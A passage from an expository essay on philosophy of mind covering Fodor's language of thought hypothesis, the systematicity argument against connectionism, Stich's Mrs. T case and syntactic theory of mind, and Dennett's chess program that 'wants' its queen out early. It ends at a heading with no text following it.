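Suppose a woman plans to watch a cricket match and believes that if it rains the match is off. She looks out of the window, sees that it is raining and concludes that the match is off. On Fodor's theory, her belief box already contains a formula that we can write as R → M, where R is Mentalese for "it rains", M for "the match is off", and the arrow for "if … then". Seeing the rain puts the formula R into the box as well. Now suppose that her brain contains a mechanism that repeats these steps:

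1. Find a formula with an arrow in it.
2. Compare the part to the left of the arrow with each of the other formulas in the box.
3. If one of them has the same shape, copy the part to the right of the arrow into the box.

The mechanism finds R → M, checks that its left-hand side is the same as the separate formula R, and adds M. She now believes that the match is off.

None of the steps mentions rain or cricket. The mechanism responds to shapes, as a lock responds to the shape of a key, and it would do the same if R meant that the kettle is boiling and M that the tea is nearly ready. Yet it never leads from true formulas to a false one, because of what the arrow means. A formula with an arrow is false only when its left-hand part is true and its right-hand part is false, so if R → M and R are both true, M must be true too.

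Many other rules would be just as mechanical but would not preserve truth. For example, a mechanism that copied the left-hand part whenever it found the right-hand part would lead the woman from "the match is off" to "it rains", even though the match might be off because half the visiting team has flu. Logicians had worked out which operations on shapes lead from truths only to truths, and Alan Turing had shown how a machine could carry out such operations. Fodor thought that together these results explained what he called "the most important fact we know about minds", which is that people who reason from true thoughts very often arrive at more true thoughts. Rationality is normative, meaning it concerns how people ought to think, and Fodor believed nobody had previously had "a remotely plausible mechanical theory of the causal powers of a normative property".

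In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor held that mental processes in general have access only to the formal properties of representations, not to their meanings, even though he was a realist about content. He thought that meanings cannot themselves cause anything in the brain, but shapes can. If the formulas have suitable shapes, and the mechanisms respond to those shapes in suitable ways, one thought will cause another in a way that fits what they mean. The woman's belief about rain leads to a belief about the match rather than an unrelated one, even though no process in her head has access to the content of either.

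A natural objection is that content then plays no part in causing behavior. If the formula R had meant something else but kept its shape, the mechanism would have done the same thing. Yet we ordinarily think that a man walks to the grocery store, and not to the post office, partly because his intention is about the grocery store. Stich drew a radical conclusion from this. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that the objection confuses two levels. The laws of psychology mention content because they concern what people with certain beliefs and desires do, while the lower-level mechanisms that make those laws hold are computational. Sciences commonly use one vocabulary for their laws and another for the underlying mechanisms. Mendel's laws of heredity, for example, are about traits and genes, but the processes that sustain them are chemical.

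I doubt that this fully meets the objection, because a property can appear in a true law without causing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely regard Fodor's attempts to settle this as problematic. Some, including Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke, instead drop the condition that computation responds only to form. They hold that a symbol's meaning can influence how the symbol is processed, although no mechanism represents that meaning. Similarly, a baseball's momentum helps to break a window that contains no representation of momentum.

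### The only game in town

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that the best psychology of the time already presupposed a language of thought. A theory of choice treats a person deciding whether to take an umbrella as comparing what would happen if she took it with what would happen if she didn't. To do that, she must be able to represent events that haven't happened, including one that never will. If learning consists of forming and testing hypotheses, the learner needs something to form them in. In perception, the brain estimates the shapes, sizes and distances of objects from a pattern of light on the retina. Many scientists since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century have thought of this as a sort of unconscious inference, which requires premises.

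Fodor thought that the only "remotely plausible" models of these processes were computational, and that computation requires a medium in which to compute. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", he concluded that we are "provisionally committed" to a language of thought. The argument was nicknamed "the only game in town". It is a reasonable way to argue in science, but it loses its force once someone finds another plausible theory.

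In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using "cognitive maps" of their surroundings. Most psychologists scorned the idea for decades, but it later won broad agreement. Evidence that animals represent the world in this way is not automatically evidence for Fodor's theory of belief, because a rat could have such a map without having anything like a sentence in its head.

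### Whoever can think that John loves Mary

By the 1980s Fodor's theory had a rival in *connectionism*, which modelled the mind with networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. Each unit typically adds up the activity that reaches it and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns by adjusting its weights and has no separate memory for storing formulas. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and long-standing advocate of computational psychology, argued that such networks could not be a theory of how people think unless they contained a language of thought.

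Part of their case was that thought is *productive*, meaning that a person could in principle have an unlimited number of different thoughts. You can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite brain can't store a separate symbol for every thought, but it can build them all from a finite stock of words and rules for combining them, if it can apply the rules to their own results.

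David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, were not persuaded, because people are very bad at sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people do better when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit is memory or attention, not knowledge of the language. People also have no trouble with other long sentences, such as those in the style of *This Is the House That Jack Built*. Still, the argument depends on attributing to people an unlimited capacity that nobody ever displays, and a sceptic can reject that idealization.

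So Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on an argument that doesn't assume people can think infinitely many thoughts. They called thought *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think certain others. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They contrasted learning a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in that position. Vocabulary isn't systematic in this way, since people do learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

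The language of thought would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought is an inner sentence made of three words, anyone who has it already has the words needed for the second. The words must also mean the same in both arrangements, which is the principle of *compositionality*. If the thoughts had no parts, we would no more expect someone who can think one to be able to think the other than we expect someone who understands "rabbit" to understand "tree".

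Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to animals, so that the argument covers thought and not just speech. If animal minds weren't systematic, many creatures should be able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They were "prepared to bet" that such creatures are rare. They also predicted that nobody would find a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", because on their theory one mechanism performs both inferences by detaching a part of the formula.

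#### The dilemma for networks

On this view, a network's nodes lack the internal structure that sentences have. One machine might get from "A and B" to "A" by writing the formula "A and B" on a tape and copying out its first part. A network might do it with a node labelled "A and B" that excites another labelled "A". Although the label "A and B" contains "A", the node contains no smaller node. The labels are for people reading the diagram, and changing them would not affect how the network runs.

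Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a systematic network, but objected that one can just as easily build a network that represents that John loves Mary and cannot represent that Mary loves John. If all the minds we know of are systematic, a theory must do more than allow for systematic minds alongside unsystematic ones. Connectionists could give their networks representations with parts, and operations that respond to the parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks would then only describe how the brain implements a language of thought, and Fodor's psychology would be unaffected.

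The demand also seems to me to count against their own theory. A symbol system could have a grammar that allows "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. Its sentences would have parts, but the system would not be systematic. To explain why human beings are systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to add that the inner grammar treats "John" and "Mary" as words of the same kind. That is a natural assumption, but the language of thought hypothesis alone doesn't imply it.

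Other critics, including Dennett, thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had exaggerated how systematic thought is. Andy Clark argued in 1991 that systematicity follows from the way we ascribe thoughts, in bundles rather than one by one. This is probably the reply that best suits an instrumentalist. If someone seemed to think that John loves Mary but could make nothing of the idea that Mary loves John, we would begin to doubt that they understood loving at all, and might take back the ascription. So we would never describe anyone as having one thought without the capacity for the other, whatever was in their head. Fodor could accept all this and still ask how a brain comes to have the abilities that make these ascriptions fit.

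Connectionists mostly tried to show that networks could have structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists do without structured representations, although several had already tried to put them into networks. Paul Smolensky and others developed ways of encoding a thought as a pattern of activity across many units. Mathematical operations can recover the patterns for "John", "loves" and "Mary" from the larger pattern, although they are not parts of it in the way that words are parts of a printed sentence. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this is structure only "in an extended sense". In their terms, one representation is a *classical constituent* of another only if it is present whenever the other is, as the formula R is present inside R → M. They thought that without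 such constituents, connectionists could not match the classical explanation of inference. David Chalmers, among others, answered that a network can operate on the structure of such patterns without first taking them apart.

By 1994 connectionists had offered half a dozen or more models in answer to the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (*Mind and Language*, 1994) says it was generally unclear whether these models met it. Part of the difficulty is that the two sides disagreed about what counts as a language of thought. If it requires literal parts, a network that reasons well without them is a rival to Fodor's theory. Murat Aydede argued that literal parts are just one way for a physical system to have sentence-like structure. On his view, a network like Smolensky's may turn out to be a language of thought in an unfamiliar form, in which case its successes would support Fodor.

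Later defences have relied more on experiments. Charles Gallistel and Adam King (2009) surveyed animal abilities, such as navigation, whose productivity they thought symbol processing could easily explain and networks without symbols could not. They argued that fairly low-level processes compute over structured symbols, but did not claim that human beliefs are relations to inner sentences. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023) updated Fodor's 1975 argument for contemporary cognitive science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments that reveal structured representations in perception don't by themselves show what sort of representation people reason with, and there may be several sorts, each with its own way of combining parts.

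### Does an inner language need a reader?

Fodor's inner sentences seem vulnerable to Dennett's complaint about theories that conceal a little man. If the woman must understand the formula R to think with it, she presumably has to represent that R stands for rain. She would need a further language for that, another to understand that one, and so on. Simon Blackburn set out an objection of this sort in 1984.

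Fodor replied that people think in Mentalese but do not read it. They use English to communicate, so they have to work out what other people's words mean, but they do not communicate in Mentalese, even with themselves. In the cricket example the mechanism got to M by comparing shapes, and nobody had to know that R means rain. Perhaps the woman understands her inner arrow in the sense that her reasoning treats it as meaning "if", but this is a fact about how she reasons, not a further thought about the arrow. I think this is a good reply, and the mechanism is also an example of what Dennett asked for, a process that looks intelligent but consists of steps that require no intelligence.

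A similar regress threatens Fodor's account of learning. He held that a child learns the word "cat" by forming and confirming the hypothesis that it stands for cats. The child has to frame this hypothesis in Mentalese, and so could learn Mentalese this way only by already having another language. Fodor concluded that Mentalese is innate, by which he meant only that it is unlearned. Critics found this preposterous because it appeared to mean that babies are born with a word for carburettors. Fodor agreed that people can't think about carburettors until they have had the right experiences, but he held that these experiences trigger the concept rather than teach it. He argued that a child who tests the hypothesis that a new word applies to whatever is green or triangular must already be able to think of things as green or triangular, and so can't acquire the concept by testing the hypothesis.

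The usual response is that people can learn in ways other than testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, argued that children build new concepts out of old ones by analogy and induction. Fodor objected that her account assumes the concepts it is supposed to explain. Anyone who thinks people have concepts has to explain where those concepts come from, including those who do not believe in inner sentences.

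*Symbols, Computation* (2012) raises a more damaging objection. Ink marks mean something because people have conventions for using them, and those conventions depend on what people believe and intend. If inner symbols get their meaning in the same way, then Fodor has explained belief by something that itself depends on belief. Fodor had already conceded in 1975 that Mentalese is not conventional, and that it might therefore be a language only by analogy. He found it "hard to care much" what we call it, since the psychology would be the same. *Symbols, Computation* grants that psychologists can do without the word "symbol", but argues that philosophers who want to explain content cannot. Logicians had shown how to link meaning and mechanism for conventional symbols, and Fodor would have to establish the link again for Mentalese.

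He therefore needed a separate theory of how an inner word gets its meaning, and in *Psychosemantics* he looked for one in the causal relations between words and things. Roughly, an inner word means *horse* because horses cause it to occur. But on a dark evening a cow may cause it too, and then it ought to mean *horse or cow*, so that nobody could ever mistake a cow for a horse. Fodor answered that the word's connection to cows depends on its connection to horses. If horses didn't cause the word to occur, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still cause it even if cows never did. Philosophers found serious problems with this theory and with its competitors. By the 2000s, when Burge called the existing proposals "hopeless", most philosophers had stopped proposing new ones.

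## Stich: cognitive science can do without belief

Fodor needed a theory of what gives inner words their meaning because he wanted the laws of psychology to mention content. But he also held that mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences. Stephen Stich thought that this undercut the case for laws about content, because psychologists could describe inner sentences by their form and causal role without settling what they mean.

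Stich defended this view in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He did not object to the idea of sentence-like states in the head. In one chapter, *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, he asks readers to picture them as English sentences on a tiny screen in the brain, with a device that scans them to draw conclusions. If covering one of the sentences stopped the device from drawing a conclusion that depended on it, we would know that the sentences were helping to produce the inference and were not just a record of it.

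A psychologist who believes in inner sentences has to say when two people have the same one. Inner sentences can be classified by content or by causal role, which makes two of them the same if they would interact in the same way with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Fodor expected the two methods to give the same results, "plus or minus a bit", but Stich argued that they give very different ones. He thought people ascribe beliefs by content but scientists ought to go by causal role, so a mature cognitive science would have no use for the everyday notion of belief.

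### Mrs. T and President McKinley

Stich's best-known example, from *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, is Mrs. T, a woman who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely when she was young, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Some weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he had been assassinated. She was sure of this, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether people who are assassinated die. She no longer knew what dying was, or whether she had died herself.

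Stich simplified the case by supposing that Mrs. T lost only her memory and could reason as well as ever. On the imaginary screen, the disease erased one sentence after another until "McKinley was assassinated" was almost the only one left. Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed at that stage that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all said she did not.

If we go by causal role, we get the opposite answer, because causal role depends on how a sentence *would* interact with others, including sentences the person doesn't have. Otto has never heard of Socrates, so his inner sentence "All men are mortal" has never led him to conclude that Socrates was mortal. But it would if he learned that Socrates was a man, so he has the same sentence as the rest of us. Mrs. T's sentence has also kept its causal role, since she would again conclude that McKinley was dead if her missing sentences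 were restored. Yet the people around her no longer count it as the belief that McKinley was assassinated.

Stich admitted that he was speculating about what such a disease does to the brain, but his point doesn't depend on a disease. His eight-year-old son could say that E = mc², and Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from the one he would express in the same words after ten or twenty years of studying science. The boy could come to share a physicist's belief without any change to his inner sentence, but he would have to acquire many related ones.

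### "S believes that p" as a judgement of similarity

Nobody can say on which day Mrs. T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Stich inferred that people who ascribe beliefs are judging how similar two states are, and similarity comes in degrees. He worked this out in *A Content Theory of Belief*, where he treats an ascription as a piece of play-acting. Someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" claims that Andrea has a belief, and then acts out saying "lead floats on mercury" to show which belief it is. Stich's analysis comes to roughly this:

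"S believes that p" means that S is in a belief state similar to the one that would be the main cause of my saying "p" if my assertion came about in the typical way.

Stich avoided the simpler wording "if I said it sincerely" because speaking sincerely means saying what one believes, so the analysis would explain belief in terms of belief. He relied instead on the idea that most assertions come about in the same typical way.

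Two belief states can be similar in three main respects:

1. *Causal pattern*: they interact in similar ways with stimuli, with other mental states and with behaviour.
2. *Ideological similarity*: they belong to similar networks of other beliefs.
3. *Reference*: the words in which the two people would express them refer to the same things.

Similarity in causal pattern is basic, since people compare two states in the other respects only if they take them to be at least roughly alike in this one. Mrs. T's belief scores highly on causal pattern and very low on ideological similarity. To isolate reference, Stich imagined a young American called Tom and a Victorian Englishman called Dick, who each say that "Ike" was a politician who played golf a lot. They know the same few things about "Ike" and would reason about him in the same way, but Tom has heard about Dwight Eisenhower and Dick about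 one of his own contemporaries with the same nickname. Most of the people Stich asked said that Tom and Dick had different beliefs.

How much each respect counts depends on the conversation. The Soviet Union is more like Canada than Cuba if we are discussing climate, but more like Cuba if we are discussing politics. Stich thought that ascriptions of belief shift in the same way, and he invented a sequel to the story of Mrs. T to show it. She sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. It is now hard to avoid saying that she did so because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. The story draws attention to the inferences she can still make and away from everything she has forgotten.

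One objection is that a person either believes something or doesn't, so belief can't be a matter of degree. Stich replied that the same seems true of being a couch, yet one can line up objects that are less and less like couches without finding a natural place to draw the line. Another objection is that belief ascriptions are often too exact to rest on similarity. But judgments of similarity can be exact too. A visitor to a gallery may call two portraits very similar although only one of the sitters wears earrings. An expert with a microscope would not call a painting and a forgery very similar if the forger had left out the earrings.

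Stich's account explains well why philosophers disagreed about animals. Suppose a dog chases a squirrel and then stands barking at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say the dog thinks the squirrel is up the tree. But if a sceptic points out that the dog doesn't know squirrels are animals and would chase a squirrel-shaped machine just as happily, this starts to sound wrong. Stich thought the ascription was true in ordinary conversation and false in conversation with the sceptic, although the dog is the same in both.

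#### Beliefs that nobody can state

If we ascribe beliefs to others by comparing them with ourselves, we should find it harder the less they are like us. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, believe that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. To understand the report, we have to imagine someone sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox, and we first think of a person who has gone mad. If we learn more about Nuer life, we may be able to imagine a sane person who says it because they have very different beliefs about many other things.

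Stich noticed that if the speaker's mind no longer filters out obvious contradictions, its states work so differently from ours that none of our sentences seems to fit them. The same problem arises if the speaker's other beliefs are very unlike ours. So we want to say both that the speaker believes that a cucumber is an ox and that we have no words for what the speaker believes. Clinicians have a similar problem with a patient who insists, apparently sincerely, that he is both Jesus Christ and a heap of dung. Stich's explanation was that people developed folk psychology for everyday dealings with one another, where such cases are rare.

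### The syntactic theory of mind

The vocabulary of belief is poorly suited to a science of behaviour because it changes with the topic of conversation and works badly for people who are unlike the scientist. Stich proposed to replace it with the *syntactic theory of mind*. On this theory, psychologists pair each cognitive state with an abstract formula, chosen so that the causal relations between states match the formal relations between formulas. They may still speak of belief-like and desire-like states, which differ in what they do, but they identify each state by its causal role and assign it no meaning.

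A psychologist can describe Mrs. T's decline in these terms by listing the formulas she has at each stage and the rules by which she gets from some formulas to others. The list gets shorter while the rules stay the same. The psychologist doesn't have to decide whether her last formula about McKinley is still the belief that he was assassinated. The psychologist can also describe a patient whose inferences have gone wrong, by writing down the faulty rules. Stich claimed similar advantages for the study of children and of people from distant cultures. If psychologists can state laws only about people whose beliefs match some sentence of the psychologists' own language, the laws won't cover anyone else, even people whose minds work in the same way.

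Defenders of content, including Pylyshyn, replied that a psychology without content would miss generalizations. One person may learn that a building is on fire by smelling smoke, another by hearing a shout and a third by reading a note. These events have nothing physical in common, but all three people come to believe that the building is on fire and leave. Stich could answer that this example counts against a psychology of neurons or stimuli but not against his own, because each event can produce a state with the same formula.

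He also thought that psychologists lose nothing by restating everyday generalizations about belief in terms of the form of mental states. Someone who believes that everyone at a party is Italian, and that all Italians love pasta, will probably come to believe that everyone at the party loves pasta. In the syntactic version, anyone with states of the forms "All As are B" and "All Bs are C" will typically acquire one of the form "All As are C". This generalization holds whatever the letters stand for, so it also covers scientists of the distant future whose theories we could not translate.

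### Could a psychology of form stand alone?

Many critics accepted that formal generalizations are possible but denied that they are enough. Egan (1989), in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, argues that Stich's theory captures no generalizations that a psychology of content can't, and that it misses many regularities in behaviour that a psychology of content explains easily. One regularity that causes trouble for Stich is that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. A syntactic theorist can say which patterns of light on the retina lead to which formula, but nothing in the theory connects the formula with dogs. Stich would have to leave this regularity to another science or show that psychologists don't need it.

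Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, turns Stich's complaints about content against his own theory. To apply a law to two people, the psychologist must know when they have states with the same formula, and the only test is causal role. But no two people's states have exactly the same causal role. Stich himself had discussed Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If someone tells Keller and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we would usually say that they come to believe the same thing, although the ways each could have come to believe it are vastly different. If the psychologist demands an exact match, hardly any law will cover both people. If a rough match is enough, the psychologist is judging similarity, which Stich wanted to avoid.

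This is probably the most damaging objection, because it uses Stich's own standard. He could answer that scientists can agree on one measure of similarity and keep to it, whereas people in conversation constantly change theirs. That would make the theory less dependent on context, but the boundaries between states would still be vague.

Tim Crane questioned whether a purely syntactic theory should use the word "syntax" at all. Fodor had explained syntactic properties as one kind of non-semantic property. In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) pointed out that an inscription also has chemical properties, which are neither semantic nor syntactic. Syntax concerns which combinations of expressions are grammatical and how they are built up, and in English the shapes of the words alone don't determine this. "Flying planes can be dangerous", for example, has two grammatical structures. Crane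 concluded that if there is a language of thought, it must have semantics as well as syntax. So he saw no stable position between Churchland, who rejected inner sentences along with beliefs, and those who kept both sentences and content.

Part of the case for this comes from the reasons for believing in inner sentences. In Crane's account, philosophers suppose that such sentences exist because thoughts have contents with recurring parts, and something in the head has to play the causal role that fits those contents. Someone who gives up the contents then has no clear reason to keep the sentences.

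Stich supported his view with an example from Fodor. Two computer programs, one simulating the Six Day War and the other a chess game, could by an unlikely coincidence be identical once translated into machine code. An engineer could fully describe how that code works without knowing whether it is about war or chess. This suggests that people can study formal structure without settling what it means, but it doesn't show how a psychologist could find that structure in a brain, where nobody has the program to consult. Aydede argues that psychologists have to use the vocabulary of content at least in the early stages of building a theory. The easiest way to discover that Mrs. T still had her sentence about McKinley, for instance, was certainly to ask her about him.

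### A network with no separate beliefs

Stich's second argument against belief doesn't depend on inner sentences. He had based the syntactic theory on the kind of psychology that Fodor favoured, and Stich (2011) says in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* that neither his own account nor Fodor's fits comfortably with connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that the models are right.

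They argued that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and other attitudes are functionally discrete states that have meanings and help to cause other attitudes and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also makes sense to ask which of someone's beliefs led to a particular conclusion or action. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, and folk psychology allows that he may have used only the one about the train, even though he had long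 believed the hotel was closed.

Many older models of memory fit this picture. In one kind, each remembered proposition has its own node in a diagram, and the modeller can delete that node without changing anything else. Ramsey and colleagues instead built a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen propositions as patterns of activity across the input units, then adjusted the connections in many small steps until the output was close to 1 for the true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and close to 0 for the false ones.

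No single part of the trained network stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each connection helps to produce many of the answers, and each answer depends on many connections. So when the network classifies "Dogs have fur" as true, it seems to make no sense to ask whether it is using its information about dogs but not its information about fish. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, and its connections ended up with different strengths throughout. Both networks classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but they share no feature that a connectionist would recognize as storing that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does.

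#### Replies to the argument

Since the claim is conditional, one can accept it and use it against connectionism. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument for this reason. Dennett and others instead denied that folk psychology describes inner causes at all. On their view, no discovery about the brain's wiring could refute folk psychology.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology describes inner causes but rejects the argument. Spreading a representation over many units doesn't show that it has no effects, and most people who worked with such networks assumed that it had some. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with its own effect, though the complicated chemical structure that realizes it may have no special significance for a biochemist. A belief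 could likewise be a distinct cause in folk psychology even if connectionists have no separate item to match it. Egan also mentions a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

Ramsey and colleagues had considered whether a belief might be a passing pattern of activity in the hidden units. They objected that people go on believing things when they are not thinking about them, whereas the pattern disappears. Egan sees no reason why the beliefs someone is using and the beliefs they merely have should be the same kind of state. Fodor also treated them differently, since he applied his theory only to attitudes that play a part in an episode of thinking.

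Egan's reply also suggests that perhaps Clouseau used his belief about the train if his brain went through the pattern of activity for the train and not the one for the hotel. Some networks that store everything in the same connections might show two such patterns and others might not, so this part of the argument depends on how human memory works. Ramsey and colleagues showed that a system could store information without storing it as separate beliefs, but a network with four hidden units is weak evidence that people store it that way.

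### Stich changes his mind

Even if folk psychology is false, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that they didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues had made this point themselves. They admitted that philosophers had no general account of how to decide whether a discarded theory was wrong about its objects or had none, and they called the decision "a judgment call". Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, found that eliminativists seldom explained how they got from the claim that folk psychology is false to the claim that there are no beliefs. They also distinguished several possible meanings of "folk psychology". On some readings it isn't a set of claims, so it can't be false, and the argument for eliminativism fails.

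In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) Stich gave up eliminativism. The argument for eliminativism needs a theory of reference, which explains how a word comes to stand for something. If "belief" stands for whatever fits what people say about beliefs, and most of what they say is false, then it stands for nothing. But if the word stands for certain states because it is causally linked to them, people may have been talking about real states and been wrong about what they are like. Stich came to doubt that any theory of reference could settle whether beliefs exist. He now wrote that it was still an open question whether scientists could make good use of content.

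In *Replies to Critics*, Stich later explained that in 1983 he had "rather naively" assumed that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. It had not. Psychologists who studied biased judgement, or why autistic children have trouble understanding other minds, constantly talked about beliefs and desires, and their work was flourishing. So when Egan asked whether content has a role in scientific psychology, Stich cautiously answered yes. He was puzzled that these psychologists did so well with a notion he still suspected was vague and dependent on context.

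By then he also had doubts about how he had reached that view. In 1983 his only evidence about what "we" would say of people like Mrs. T had been his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. Later studies suggested that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's, and Stich now thought it dangerous to assume that his account of how ordinary people ascribe beliefs was even roughly right.

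## The chess program that "wants" to get its queen out early

In the early 1980s Fodor and Stich disagreed about whether psychologists should care what an inner sentence means, but both took seriously the idea that a separate stored sentence lies behind each belief that affects what someone does. In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett (1977) had already described a case that challenged this idea. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett saw no reason to expect that what we say about people's beliefs would match the processes in their heads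 any more directly.

### A habit without a rule

Dennett did not explain how the program worked, but a much cruder one is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a program chooses its moves in three steps:

1. List every move that the rules allow.
2. For each one, work out the resulting position and count the moves its own side would have there if it could move again at once.
3. Play the move with the highest count.

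The program ignores the opponent's replies, so it plays badly. Suppose it plays White, and each side has opened by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares (1.e4 e5 in chess notation). White now has 29 legal moves. The table compares this position with the positions after two of those moves: the queen to h5, on the edge of the board, and the pawn in front of the queen to d4.

| White's legal moves with | Now | After queen to h5 | After pawn to d4 |
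|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Knights | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bishops | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Queen | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| King | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 39 | 38 |

A queen can move any distance in a straight line or along a diagonal, but on its home square White's own pieces restrict it. From h5 it has 13 moves, and the king can also move to the square the queen has left, which brings White's total to 39. Moving the queen's pawn two squares opens lines for a bishop and the queen, but gives White only 38 moves. No move gives more than 39, and the only other move that gives 39 is queen to g4, so the program brings its queen out however it breaks the tie. If both sides begin with the queen's pawn instead, the program puts its queen on d3, which gives it 42 moves, against at most 38 if the queen stays at home.

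An opponent who knows that the program "likes to get its queen out early" can exploit this. After queen to g4, for example, Black can attack the queen at once by moving a knight to f6. Yet the program contains no instruction or formula about bringing out the queen, only the rules for how each piece moves and a procedure for counting.

Fodor's representational theory of mind requires an inner sentence for each attitude, but the ascription to the chess program seems true and predicts well even though no inner sentence corresponds to it. Fodor could have denied that chess programs think anything, but he granted for the sake of argument that this one did, because the same problem arises for people. A beginner might bring out her queen in every game because she likes having plenty of moves to choose from, without ever having thought that she ought to bring it out. Fodor also could not treat the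 queen case as a belief that the program would adopt if the question came up, because he recognized that the program actually operates on the principle.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1987), in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, conceded that his theory was "much too strong" if it required a formula for every attitude. He also rejected an easy way to save it, which was to suppose that the program must at least store the detailed rules that produce its early queen moves. As Robert Cummins had pointed out, for any machine that computes something by following stored instructions, there is another that computes the same thing with its procedure wired in. An engineer could build the move-counter from circuits that list, count and compare, with no stored instructions.

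Every machine must have some of its rules wired in. Philosophers often trace this point to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still draws no conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and so on for ever. The woman with the cricket match would be in the same position if she had only formulas in her head. She has R and R → M. If we add a formula meaning "whenever R and R → M are true, M is true", she has three premises but is no closer to concluding that the match is off, because nothing carries out the step. Fodor said that a computer whose principles were all merely written down would be like a blackboard: "When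 you turn the thing on, nothing happens."

Ryle had used a similar regress against philosophers who explained intelligent action by rules that the agent consults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he argued that people learn to follow rules by practice and sometimes do it badly, so following rules requires the intelligence the philosophers were trying to explain.

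Fodor therefore gave up the claim that a system must explicitly represent the rules it follows, but still held that it must explicitly represent the things the rules apply to. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a thought occurs as an episode in a mental process, a formula in the system must express its content. But the rules that lead from one formula to the next can be features of the hardware, or can emerge from more detailed procedures. A chess machine must explicitly represent actual and possible positions because it computes over them (researchers have since looked for such representations of the board inside language models trained on chess games). The move-counter must represent the position with the queen on h5 and presumably the number 39. The thought "better get the queen out early" never occurs as a step in the computation; we use it to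 describe where the steps lead.

A second program might read through a stored list of advice, including "bring the queen out early", and add points to any move that follows the advice. Because this program consults the advice as it runs, Fodor would say that the advice must be explicit. The two programs might open many games identically. But if someone changed the rules so that a queen could move only one square at a time, the move-counter would leave its queen on its starting square, because moving it to e2, the only square available, would block the bishop. The second program would still bring its queen out. So Fodor's distinction can affect behaviour, although an opponent might never play a game that reveals it.

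Fodor was retreating from his earlier position. In a 1975 note that Dennett quotes, he had held that what organisms do is special because a representation of the rules they follow is among the causes of their behaviour. Dennett had asked whether a fish finding its proper depth differs importantly from a diving bell settling at its own. By 1987 Fodor accepted that creatures can comply with rules they do not represent, as planets comply with Kepler's laws.

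#### Core cases

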